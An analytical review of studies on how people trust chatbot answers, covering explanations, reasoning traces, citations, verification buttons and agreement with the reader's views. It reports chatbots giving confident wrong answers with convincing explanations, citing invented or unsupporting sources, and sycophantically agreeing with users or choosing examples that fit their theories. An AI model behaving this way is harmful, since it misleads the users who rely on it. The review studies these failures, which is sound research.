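Votes don't measure trust, because someone who votes for answer A may believe both answers and like A's layout, or doubt both and find A less bad. Votes don't measure reliance either, because the voter need not act on the answer. Arena's leaderboard for AI agents, launched in June 2026, comes a little closer to measuring reliance by using signs such as whether people download the files an agent produces.

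In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) asked clinicians on their platform to choose between two answers to a medical question and to score each for accuracy. Across about 5,200 comparisons, clinicians chose the answer they scored as more accurate in 61% of cases, an equally accurate one in 37% and a less accurate one in 2%. Something other than judged accuracy must therefore have determined well over a third of the choices.

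Presentation is one possible explanation for the votes. Length, clarity and completeness together predicted them slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.588 versus 0.551, where 0 means no predictive value). Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features. That label is doubtful because the clinicians themselves rated clarity and completeness, and completeness can be a matter of substance, as when an answer omits a drug interaction. On the same scale, Liu's 11 features scored only 0.044 for Arena votes. The audiences differ, but the gap suggests that the clinicians' ratings of clarity and completeness provided most of the predictive value and that length added little.

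In these data, clinicians marked 50% of the longer answers as failing on accuracy, compared with 24% of the shorter ones. If the two groups were the same size, about 40% of the acceptable answers and two-thirds of the failing ones were long, so length had a likelihood ratio of about 0.6 for acceptability. Difficult cases probably explain much of this, because they tend to produce both long answers and mistakes. Yet when clinicians compared two answers to the same question, they usually chose the longer one.

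## Explanations and visible reasoning

Much of a long answer is explanation. Suppose someone asks a chatbot in which month the Earth is closest to the Sun, and it answers "July". It then explains that the Earth's orbit is slightly oval, so its distance from the Sun changes during the year, and that the Earth receives more sunlight when it is closer. Because July is one of the hottest months, the chatbot concludes, the Earth must be closest then. Given only "July", the reader could judge just whether it sounds plausible, but the explanation also gives them a series of steps, each of which seems to lead to the next.

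The answer is wrong, because the Earth is closest to the Sun in early January. Yet its steps don't contradict one another, and the first two statements are true. The mistake is the unstated assumption that distance makes some months hotter than others. To catch it, the reader needs a fact from elsewhere, for example that July is midwinter in Australia. People who ask a question can check an explanation for consistency by reading it carefully, but they often lack the knowledge to check its premises.

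*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found signs that readers rely on the first kind of check. The researchers asked 80 crowdworkers, in five groups, to judge claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation of why each claim was true or false. When the explanation reached the wrong verdict, this group got 35% of the claims right, while people who judged the same claims without help got 49% right. When participants rejected a wrong explanation, their most common reason was that it contradicted itself (41% of such cases). For instance, ChatGPT called a claim about Charles Evans Hughes's death and burial false, then confirmed that he died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, as the claim said.

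### Explanations with and without sources

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of explanations. The researchers first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of 48 tasks, and participants accepted it in nine of those. Their average confidence in these nine wrong answers was 6.15 out of 7, slightly higher than in the right answers they accepted (5.97).

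In the main experiment, 308 people each answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They saw replies from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers generated an explanation for each answer, right or wrong, by asking ChatGPT why that answer was correct. They showed the answer alone, with the explanation, with three links to real and relevant web pages, or with both. The last row of the table shows false trust, calculated from the acceptance rates.

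| | Answer alone | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy, AI right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Participants' accuracy, AI wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| Confidence in own answer, AI right (1–7) | 4.55 | 5.26 | 5.50 | 5.83 |
| Confidence in own answer, AI wrong (1–7) | 4.92 | 5.47 | 5.43 | 5.61 |
| Rating of the AI's justification, AI right (1–7) | 2.58 | 5.52 | 4.45 | 5.99 |
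| Rating of the AI's justification, AI wrong (1–7) | 2.81 | 5.51 | 3.90 | 5.44 |
| False trust | 53.8% | 51.4% | 48.2% | 49.0% |

Participants accepted more of the AI's answers when it gave an explanation, whether the answers were right or wrong. When the explanation had no sources, they rated the justification for wrong answers at 5.51 and for right answers at 5.52, so their ratings did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Explanations also made participants less curious. After a wrong answer alone, 65% wrote a follow-up question they would want to ask, compared with 28% after a wrong answer with an explanation.

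Even so, explanations did slightly more good than harm here. They raised accuracy by 11 points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was wrong, so overreliance rose while false trust fell, as it did with Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations. The choice of questions probably matters, because Kim and colleagues kept only those that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, so many people's hunches were wrong. Participants who saw answers without explanations accepted more of the wrong ones than of the right ones, and explanations led some participants to abandon a wrong hunch.

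Sources on their own made participants more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones. Participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. The pages they found were mostly accurate, but a chatbot's sources may not be. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of the benefit on wrong answers, where accuracy fell from 31.8% to 23.1%.

### Contradictions and missing steps

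Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants who saw one of these three explanations got the question right 30.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for those who saw a consistent explanation of a wrong answer. But about 70% still accepted an answer that its own explanation refuted, and accuracy was only roughly as high as for wrong answers without explanations (27%, with and without sources). Because the contradictions arose by accident in three questions, something else about those questions may have helped.

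None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so in this set a contradiction always meant the answer was wrong. Consistency was much weaker evidence that an answer was right, because nine of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were also consistent. This gives a likelihood ratio of 1.33, so for an AI that is right half the time, a consistent explanation should raise a reader's estimate that the answer is right from 50% to 57%. Participants accepted 83% of the consistent explanations for wrong answers.

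A contradiction gives readers two statements to compare, whereas the July explanation fails because something is missing from it. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of flaw in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 people one picture with a short moral scenario, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable, and step-by-step reasoning for the verdict. They left some of the reasoning sound. In the rest, they removed an important step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

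When participants were asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 69% said yes if it had a contradiction, 66% if it had an invented detail and 39% if it was missing a step. Since 16% also reported an error in sound reasoning, the true detection rate for missing steps is probably lower than 39%. Ordinary readers would presumably do worse, because nobody asks them to look for errors. Missing steps were also the most common flaw in unaltered reasoning from six AI models, and the models were worst at detecting them.

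A flaw in the system's reasoning barely lowered trust unless participants noticed it. Those who missed the flaw rated their trust at 3.12 out of 7, compared with 3.23 for people who had seen sound reasoning and 1.99 for those who noticed a flaw. Some participants may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating, which is how people treat most arguments in conversation.

Park and colleagues also varied the tone. When the reasoning used words such as "definitely" and "obvious", 40.5% of participants reported an error, compared with 47.0% for neutral wording and 50.4% for hedged wording. Trust and agreement with the verdict hardly changed. The researchers conclude that a confident tone makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But the three percentages seem to include false alarms about sound reasoning, because they average about 46%, close to the rate for all the reasoning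 (48%) and well below the rate for flawed reasoning (58%). A confident tone may have made people less willing to report errors in both sound and flawed reasoning, without making them worse at telling the two apart.

### Reasoning traces and their summaries

The explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment justified an answer already chosen. A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it looks like a record of how the model reached that answer. It may be a poor record, since researchers have found that models do not always follow the reasoning they write out. Many products show only a summary of the trace, or a status label such as "analysing".

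In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that displays of reasoning encourage people to hand over their judgement. Phrases like "upon reconsidering the evidence" resemble human deliberation, so readers describe the system as thinking. This alone doesn't make them defer to it, just as they wouldn't trust most people to calculate a drug dose simply because people can think. They must also believe that the system knows better, and decades of headlines about machines beating experts have encouraged that belief. Lack and colleagues want AI literacy training to warn people against asking models for their reasons. Their argument is conceptual, and they didn't test it on readers.

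Palod and colleagues' experiment with engineering entrance problems partly tests this. The two groups already described saw the answer alone or with an explanation in its favour. Three other groups saw, respectively, the full trace from the model DeepSeek R1, a summary of that trace, and arguments both for and against the answer. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers and earned money for correct judgements.

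| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | Readers who said it showed how the AI reached its answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

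Palod and colleagues call traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", but their figures don't support this for traces. People who saw a trace accepted no more wrong answers than people who saw nothing, and they accepted many more right ones. They judged 60.4% of the answers correctly overall, the same as the group that saw arguments on both sides. The paper reports no significance tests, and with groups this small, a difference of less than about 14 percentage points could easily be chance. The only larger difference from the group that saw nothing is the increase in right answers accepted by people who saw a trace.

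Raw traces may have helped because they include doubts, repeated checks and abandoned attempts, some of which may show that the model is struggling. A summary removes most of these. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, false trust was lowest with the trace (43.9%) and slightly higher with arguments for and against (45.9%). With a one-sided explanation it was 53.6%, about the same as with no trace or explanation (54.3%). These subgroups are small, but the results give no reason to think that the raw trace was the most dangerous format for inexperienced readers.

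However, finding a trace helpful was only a weak sign that the answer was right. When participants said that a trace had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, compared with 36% when they said it hadn't. The paper's figures imply that about 55% of the answers with "helpful" traces were right, compared with 44% of the others. This difference in accuracy is far too small to justify the difference in acceptance.

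The one-sided explanation was the format that most readers credited with showing how the AI reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterwards. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how a model would answer follow-up questions. The model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61% to 63%.

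Better displays might make reasoning traces easier to read. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) note in *RETRACE* that one small model writes an average of more than 15,000 tokens per mathematical question. Their 18 participants understood a model's strategy better, and with less effort, when they could explore the trace as an interactive diagram. The experiment measured comprehension, so it doesn't show whether the diagrams would help people reject wrong answers.

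Visible reasoning can also lead readers to give too little weight to something they know and the AI doesn't. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) had 752 people predict which job candidates a company had hired. In the first half, participants and the AI saw the same ratings of education and experience. In the second half, participants also saw a rating of how well the candidate's personality fitted the job, and the researchers told them the AI lacked it. This rating mattered more to the outcome than either of the others.

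In the second half, participants had an extra rating that the AI lacked, so its reasoning could be coherent but always missed the most important premise. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when its reasoning was hidden, 81.3% when they saw a brief version and 81.7% when they saw a long one. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 for those who saw the brief version and 15.0 for those who saw the long one. The smaller gains may partly reflect a better start, since visible reasoning helped slightly in the first half, when the AI was the better judge. The effects are modest, and every group relied on the AI less once they had the extra rating. This gives some support to Lack and colleagues' concern about deference, but much less than their argument would lead one to expect.

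### Experiments in which the explanation made no difference

Other researchers have varied the explanation and found no reliable effect. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, gave 208 people eight claims that professional fact-checkers had examined, each with an AI's verdict and a percentage for its certainty. One group also read an explanation of the verdict. A second read an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, such as a conflict between two documents. A third saw only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. The three groups did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict, in their confidence in their own decisions or in their trust in the system. (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* is a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiment, so the two count as one result.)

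| | Verdict explained | Certainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the AI's verdict when it was right | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used the AI's verdict when it was wrong | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |

This result deserves weight because the experiment had more people in each group than Palod and colleagues' did, and a 90% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, though it could have missed a small one. Explaining the verdict raised the use of wrong verdicts by 4.0 points, compared with 4.6 in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 3.8 in Palod and colleagues'. The three experiments' results for wrong answers are therefore more similar than their conclusions. Their results differ more for right answers, where explanations added 11 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment and 14 in Palod and colleagues', but only 3 in this one.

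The task may explain that difference. Everyone in the fact-checking experiment could read the two documents behind each verdict in the same window, and 64% opened both for every claim, so an explanation had less to add. In early trials, people had concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers added a time limit and changed the question. Participants now chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, instead of judging a claim true or false. A doubtful reader could withhold judgement, whereas Kim and colleagues' participants had to pick one of two answers. The group without an explanation also saw the AI's certainty, which was a strong cue.

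Access to the documents probably mattered more than any of the explanations. Across Warren and colleagues' three groups, participants used 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 2. The ratio was 1.28 for Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanations and 0.94 for Kim and colleagues' explanations without sources. This comparison is only suggestive, because Warren and colleagues had no group without documents and their claims may have been easier to judge. Si and colleagues compared documents with explanations directly. On claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people who read ten Wikipedia passages were right 54% of the time, against 35% for those who read ChatGPT's explanation. People who read both were right 43% of the time, which did not differ reliably from either of the other figures.

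*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested ways of communicating the risks of using AI for health information, including a "mechanistic explanation", which is different from giving reasons for a particular answer. The explanation had no effect on people's confidence in their decisions about relying on AI. Its effect on general trust narrowly missed significance in the main test and narrowly reached it in a second one. These results provide little evidence about whether a persuasive argument for a wrong diagnosis would mislead a patient.

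### What each format costs

People accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw arguments for and against an answer instead of a one-sided explanation. When Si and colleagues showed people ChatGPT's case for and against each claim, without its own verdict, accuracy rose from 35% to 56% on the claims ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% on those it had got right. Readers had to decide which side was better, and ChatGPT could generate false support for the weaker one. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT correctly ranked him fifth when arguing against the claim, but repeated that he was third when arguing for it.

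ChatGPT in 2023 also helped readers accidentally, because it sometimes could not argue for the wrong side and conceded the point. In 27% of their comments, participants said they had relied on both sides agreeing. A model that argues either side well would remove that clue.

As with hedges, whether a safer format improves readers' overall accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. If the format lowers their accuracy by L percentage points when the AI is right and raises it by G points when the AI is wrong, it lowers their overall accuracy once the AI is right more than G / (G + L) of the time. The table applies this formula to the experiments.

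| Change of format | Accuracy when AI is right | Accuracy when AI is wrong | AI accuracy at which the change stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided explanation → for and against (Si and colleagues) | −14 | +21 | 60% |
| One-sided explanation → for and against (Palod and colleagues) | −6.3 | +11.1 | 64% |
| Explanation → Wikipedia passages (Si and colleagues) | −8 | +19 | 70% |
| Explanation → sources only (Kim and colleagues) | −4.8 | +14.6 | 75% |
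| Explanation and sources → sources only (Kim and colleagues) | −6.5 | +8.7 | 57% |

The thresholds are rough because the samples are small and the questions were hard. They are all well below the accuracy of a good current model on everyday questions. Based on Si and colleagues' figures, if a system is right 95% of the time, replacing its explanations with arguments for and against would make readers reject about 13 right answers for each wrong one they caught. Participants also took longer to read the Wikipedia passages, spending about two and a half minutes on each claim, compared with one minute with an explanation.

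In Kim and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, adding sources raised accuracy on both right and wrong answers. The gains were 6.2 and 10.0 points respectively when the answer had no explanation, and 1.7 and 5.9 points when it had one. Si and colleagues suggest showing an explanation when it is probably right and the original passages when it is probably wrong. That would spare readers the extra work of reading passages for most answers, but it requires a system that can identify which of its explanations are probably wrong.

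## Citations, and whether people check them

Suppose the chatbot that wrongly said the Earth is closest to the Sun in July had linked to an observatory's page about the Earth's orbit. A reader who didn't open the link would see only that the answer had a source, which suggests that it was researched. A reader who opened it would find that the Earth is closest in early January. The link is only a cue until the reader takes the time to open it and read the evidence.

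A human author's reference is some sign of care even if the reader never opens it, because finding a source takes time and inventing one can ruin a reputation. A language model can produce a reference in a few tokens, so its references are weaker evidence of care. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer and link to the pages they found, so their links usually lead to real pages, but a real page on the right subject may still not support the sentence that cites it.

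### Trust in links that nobody has opened

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, while others saw one or five, shown as small numbers after the answer. For about half of those who saw citations, the citations led to pages a search engine had found for that answer. For the rest, they led to pages picked at random from other participants' questions.

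Answers got an average rating of 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one citation and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations could be due to chance. The researchers added the citations after GPT-4 had written the answers and randomly chose who would see them, so a citation was not evidence that an answer was right.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their figures support this only weakly. In their regression, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones about 0.13, which could easily be chance. Most participants couldn't have known which kind they had, because the web address appeared only when they moved the mouse over the citation number. They did this for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If the gap of 0.27 points between relevant and random citations came only from those answers, random citations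 would have had to lower the ratings of those answers by nearly three points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, so some of the gap probably reflects differences between the two groups of people.

Participants who checked citations more often gave lower trust ratings. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone involves not monitoring them. People who already doubted an answer may have been more likely to check it, or checking may have made them doubt it. Participants' trust in the chatbot's later answers did not fall significantly after they checked a random citation.

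*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 4,927 American adults, provides stronger evidence on false links. Participants read text from Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above search results, on nine topics such as gun control and adult vaccines. Reference links raised their trust in the text and their willingness to share it. Broken, invalid or invented links raised trust as much as valid ones. The researchers compared each person's ratings with and without valid links, so differences between groups can't explain this result. The effect was larger among people without a college degree, but links significantly raised trust on only three of the nine topics.

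Formal rating scales can also reward citations. *Evaluating the ability of AI chatbots to provide informed consent information* compared four chatbots' explanations of cancer operations using a modified version of DISCERN, a questionnaire for judging health information. The modified version gives points for references, and Gemini came first largely because it gave references and the other three gave none. All of Gemini's references were legitimate, so it deserved the points in this case.

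### What a reader would find

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 health questions each. Two experts judged 49.6% of the 250 answers problematic, according to HealthDay's *chatbots do not perform well for misinformation prone health topics* (2026). CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time* reports that the references had a median completeness score of 40%, and that the chatbots answered confidently, with few caveats and only two refusals. No chatbot reliably produced a fully accurate reference list, according to *Half of AI health answers are wrong even though they sound convincing*.

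An incomplete reference is harder to look up, but it isn't necessarily false. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation, such as stem cells and nutrition, so the error rate doesn't apply to health questions in general. The audit, published in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, tested five companies' models from February 2025, which are now well out of date.

Newer models still invent references when they work from memory. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) tested models without web search and found fabrication rates from 10.2% to 98.4%. Across the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses gave an invented reference and 31.8% got every checked detail right. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, but it answered only about half the time, so about a fifth of the references it did give must have been invented.

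In an early test by Walters and Wilder, GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. The test used short literature reviews on 42 topics from many disciplines, according to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026). The rates in the previous paragraph therefore don't show that models have got worse since GPT-4. The invented references often combined real authors' names with titles that didn't exist, which might make them more convincing to a reader who knew the field and recognised the names.

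Web search mostly stops models from citing sources that don't exist, but it doesn't stop them from citing sources that don't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write research reports with links. They then tested whether each link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the claim. The table gives the results for four models. Its last column is calculated from the two before it, assuming that any page supporting a claim is also on topic.

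| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim | Support among on-topic pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% | 80% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% | 51% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% | 45% |

A quick look at the source is a poor check. A link from GPT-5.4 has a 48% chance of supporting the claim it is cited for, and seeing that the page is on the right subject raises that chance only to 51%. To learn more, a reader would have to find the relevant passage and compare it with the answer.

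When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on how many times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims in its reports fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly all the links still worked and led to relevant pages.

The paper calls this measure factual accuracy, but a true claim fails the test if the cited page doesn't mention it. The scoring was also strict in treating a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. A language model made the judgements, after the researchers had calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of them. The exact percentages are uncertain, but strict scoring alone is unlikely to explain why so few links supported the claim when so many were relevant.

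### Who checks, and where they look

A reader who distrusts a chatbot's links can search the web instead. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) tested how people use this option. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which country has the most forest per person. Each question came with a chatbot's answer, which was right half the time and included working links. A button opened a Google search, and participants could use any other website or chatbot. A browser extension recorded the pages they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on participants' memories.

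Participants still relied heavily on the chatbot. After adjusting for the other factors in the researchers' model, the odds that a participant answered correctly were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The experiment had no group without web access, so it can't show how much web access helped.

Checking depended mainly on the person. Eighty-two participants visited at least one website other than an AI tool on all six questions, while 63 never did. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check elsewhere, and those who thought a question was hard for the chatbot were more likely to search the web. The chatbot's accuracy made no significant difference to whether people checked.

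Yazan and colleagues describe this trust as something participants had before the task, but measured it afterward. A participant who had looked up three answers and found them wrong might well have reported less trust. People willing to install a tracking extension may also differ from other chatbot users.

Participants rarely used the citations. Only about 20 of their roughly 2,000 visits to non-AI pages (1%) were to pages the chatbot had linked to. Participants who wanted to check an answer preferred to run their own search. That can be sensible, since a separate search may find a source that contradicts the answer.

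In this experiment, however, visiting more non-AI pages did not make people more accurate. This is partly because the researchers chose questions with conflicting sources online and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results. The correct answer to the forest question was Suriname. The chatbot named French Guiana, which has more forest per person but is a French territory, not a country. Someone searching in a hurry could easily find a page that seemed to confirm the mistake.

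Participants who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate overall. But they were no more accurate on questions where they consulted these tools more than they usually did, so the habit may just be more common among people who are good at this kind of task. Participants who knew AI terms such as "hallucination" also gave better answers when the chatbot was wrong, although they didn't check more often.

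### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

Yazan and colleagues also gave half of the participants a warmer chatbot, whose answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and an offer to explore the topic further. The warmer manner didn't change how often people checked, but people agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm.

Warmth had a significant effect on agreement only when the chatbot was wrong, a result the researchers emphasise, but the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right (0.66 against 0.72 on the statistical model's scale) and narrowly missed significance. The simplest reading is that warmth made people somewhat more likely to agree with any answer, without significantly changing their accuracy. Some developers train models to be warm, which can change the content of their answers as well as the tone.

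In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) report the Penn State experiment in which people trusted a chatty health assistant more than a flat one, even though it gave them false information. The researchers told the 477 participants that they were helping to test a new assistant. One of its false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Liao and Sundar's explanation is that conversation suppresses the common belief that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions.

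Each participant also saw one of four versions of the interface. One had no verification feature, one had a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, one had a verification button that people had to click to continue, and one had a verification button that they could ignore. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it.

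The people who chose to click may have been more sceptical from the start, so the compulsory button is the better test of what checking does. But the experiment used only false answers, so it can't show whether the button helps people tell true answers from false ones.

### More doubt, but no more editing

Another way to make checking easier is to match each claim with its evidence. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that splits an AI answer and its source papers into separate claims. The interface shows which of the answer's claims the papers support, which they don't, and which relevant claims the answer left out. Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA used it to edit an AI-written text of about 300 words on Mars missions, and they edited another text with an ordinary interface that highlighted the source passage for a sentence.

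Their trust in the language model averaged 3.68 out of 7 with the new interface and 4.22 with the ordinary one. The researchers measured reliance by how little people changed the draft:

reliance = 1 − (word edits needed to turn the draft into the final text) / (word count of the longer text)

They left out common words such as "the". A score of 1 means nothing changed. The averages were 0.75 with the new interface and 0.73 with the ordinary one, a difference well within chance.

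Participants had only about 20 minutes for each task, and some complained that the system was slow. One said time pressure made them rely on the AI more and check less. Participants also rated the new interface as less usable (4.48 against 5.05 out of 7), and one found it cluttered on a small laptop. With more time and practice, their doubts might have led to more edits.

Counting edits also measures reliance imperfectly. A researcher who checks a paragraph, finds it correct and leaves it alone gets the same score as one who never read it. One participant, for example, changed nothing but asked the chatbot questions to verify its responses. Finding out whether the interface reduced overreliance would have required counting the errors left in the final texts.

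### Being able to check and checking

How often people check depends partly on how much effort it takes and on what counts as a check.

| Experiment | What counted as checking | How often people did it |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Moving the mouse over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues | Opening a source link | About a quarter of the time |
| Liao and Sundar | Clicking an optional verification button | Nearly half of participants |
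| Yazan and colleagues | Visiting any non-AI website | About 55% of questions |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because Liao and Sundar's participants had one answer to check, for a health question chosen from a list of samples, while Ding and colleagues' participants had ten, for questions they had made up for the study.

If few readers check citations, adding them can increase overreliance, even if every check catches the error. Suppose a reader accepts 80% of wrong answers that have no citations. With citations, the reader checks 10% of answers and catches every error among them. If the reader still accepts 80% of the unchecked wrong answers, overreliance, measured as the share of all wrong answers accepted, falls to 72% (0.9 × 80%). But if citations lead the reader to accept more than about 89% of the unchecked wrong answers, overreliance rises above the original 80%. In Kim and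 colleagues' experiment, where the sources were mostly accurate, sources improved accuracy on both right and wrong answers.

Readers also have good reasons not to check everything. If a system is right 95% of the time and each check takes two minutes, a reader who checks answers at random will spend 40 minutes, on average, for every error found. Readers would find errors faster if they could pick out the answers most likely to be wrong, but participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked right and wrong answers about equally often.

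## Agreement with what the reader already believes

Readers who never open a link can still compare an answer with what they already believe. This takes no extra time and is a sensible test for someone who knows the subject. Suppose a gardener can answer 80% of yes-or-no questions about pruning correctly, and a chatbot can answer 70%. If the gardener doesn't reveal their own view, and their mistakes are unrelated to the chatbot's, both will be right on 56 questions in 100 and both wrong on 6. When they agree, they are right 56 times in 62, or about 90% of the time. Agreement lets the gardener be surer of the answer and gives them some reason to trust the chatbot more, since a good chatbot would agree with them more often than a poor one.

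Readers who judge a chatbot by whether it agrees with them can judge it only as well as they know the subject. Good and poor chatbots agree equally often with a reader who is right half the time, so that reader can't use agreement to tell them apart. If the reader holds a common misconception, a chatbot that agrees is more likely to be a poor one.

Agreement also loses its value as evidence of accuracy if the chatbot adapts its answer to the reader's view. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Someone who asks "Hydrangeas need pruning in autumn, don't they?" has shown which answer would please them. The table shows what happens if the chatbot repeats the gardener's view on some questions and answers the rest independently.

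| Questions on which the chatbot repeats the gardener's view | Gardener is right when it agrees | Gardener is right when it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 63% |
| Half | 84% | 63% |
| Nine in ten | 81% | 63% |
| All | 80% | – |

In the last row, the gardener is right 80% of the time with or without the chatbot's agreement. In the other rows, disagreement remains fully informative because this chatbot disagrees only when it answers independently. A reader who suspects sycophancy should therefore discount agreement but take disagreement seriously.

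Real models can be sycophantic enough for this to matter. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) cites a finding by Wang and colleagues that models from seven families agreed with users' incorrect beliefs 63.7% of the time on average. Even if a model with that average agreed with every correct belief, its agreement would be only about 1.6 times (1/0.637) as likely when the user was right as when the user was wrong. That would raise the gardener's 80% only to 86%. Agreement may also become less informative as a conversation goes on. Penn State's *AI-powered chatbots can become too agreeable over time, researchers report* describes research in which long conversations and stored details about users made chatbots more likely to mirror users' views.

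### Facts: examples chosen to fit a theory

A chatbot can mislead users without stating anything false, if it chooses true examples that fit their theory. Batista and Griffiths model a user who has seen some initial evidence, d₀, and holds several hypotheses with different degrees of belief. The user tells the chatbot one of them, h*, picking it with a probability equal to their belief in it. An unbiased chatbot would ignore h* and draw its next example, d₁, from the world. A sycophantic one draws an example that would be typical if h* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates by Bayes' rule as usual. Averaged over all such users, belief in any hypothesis h stays where it was:

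E[p(h | d₀, d₁)] = p(h | d₀)

Across users, the chatbot produces example d₁ with probability Σ p(d₁ | h*) p(h* | d₀), summed over the hypotheses h* they might name. The same sum is the denominator in Bayes' rule, so the two cancel when averaged over examples, and users' average belief stays where it started.

Individual users' beliefs still change. Suppose everyone gives theory A a 60% chance and theory B a 40% chance, and 80% of the examples typical of each theory favour that theory. On average, users who name A end up 74% sure of A, and users who name B end up 61% sure of B. If 60 of every 100 users name A and the rest name B, the average belief in A is still 60%. Both groups have become surer of the theory they named, but together they have learned nothing about which theory is true. If A were true, an unbiased chatbot would have moved both groups to an average of 74% on A.

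The only mistake these users make is to treat the examples as independent evidence, and they need no bias of their own to make it. United Nations University's blog post *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes another model with a further step, in which the chatbot's validation of an idea leads the user to propose a bolder version, which it also validates.

Batista and Griffiths tested their account on 557 people with a variant of a classic reasoning task. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to guess the rule that produced them. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Between rounds, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 gave them another sequence.

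| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

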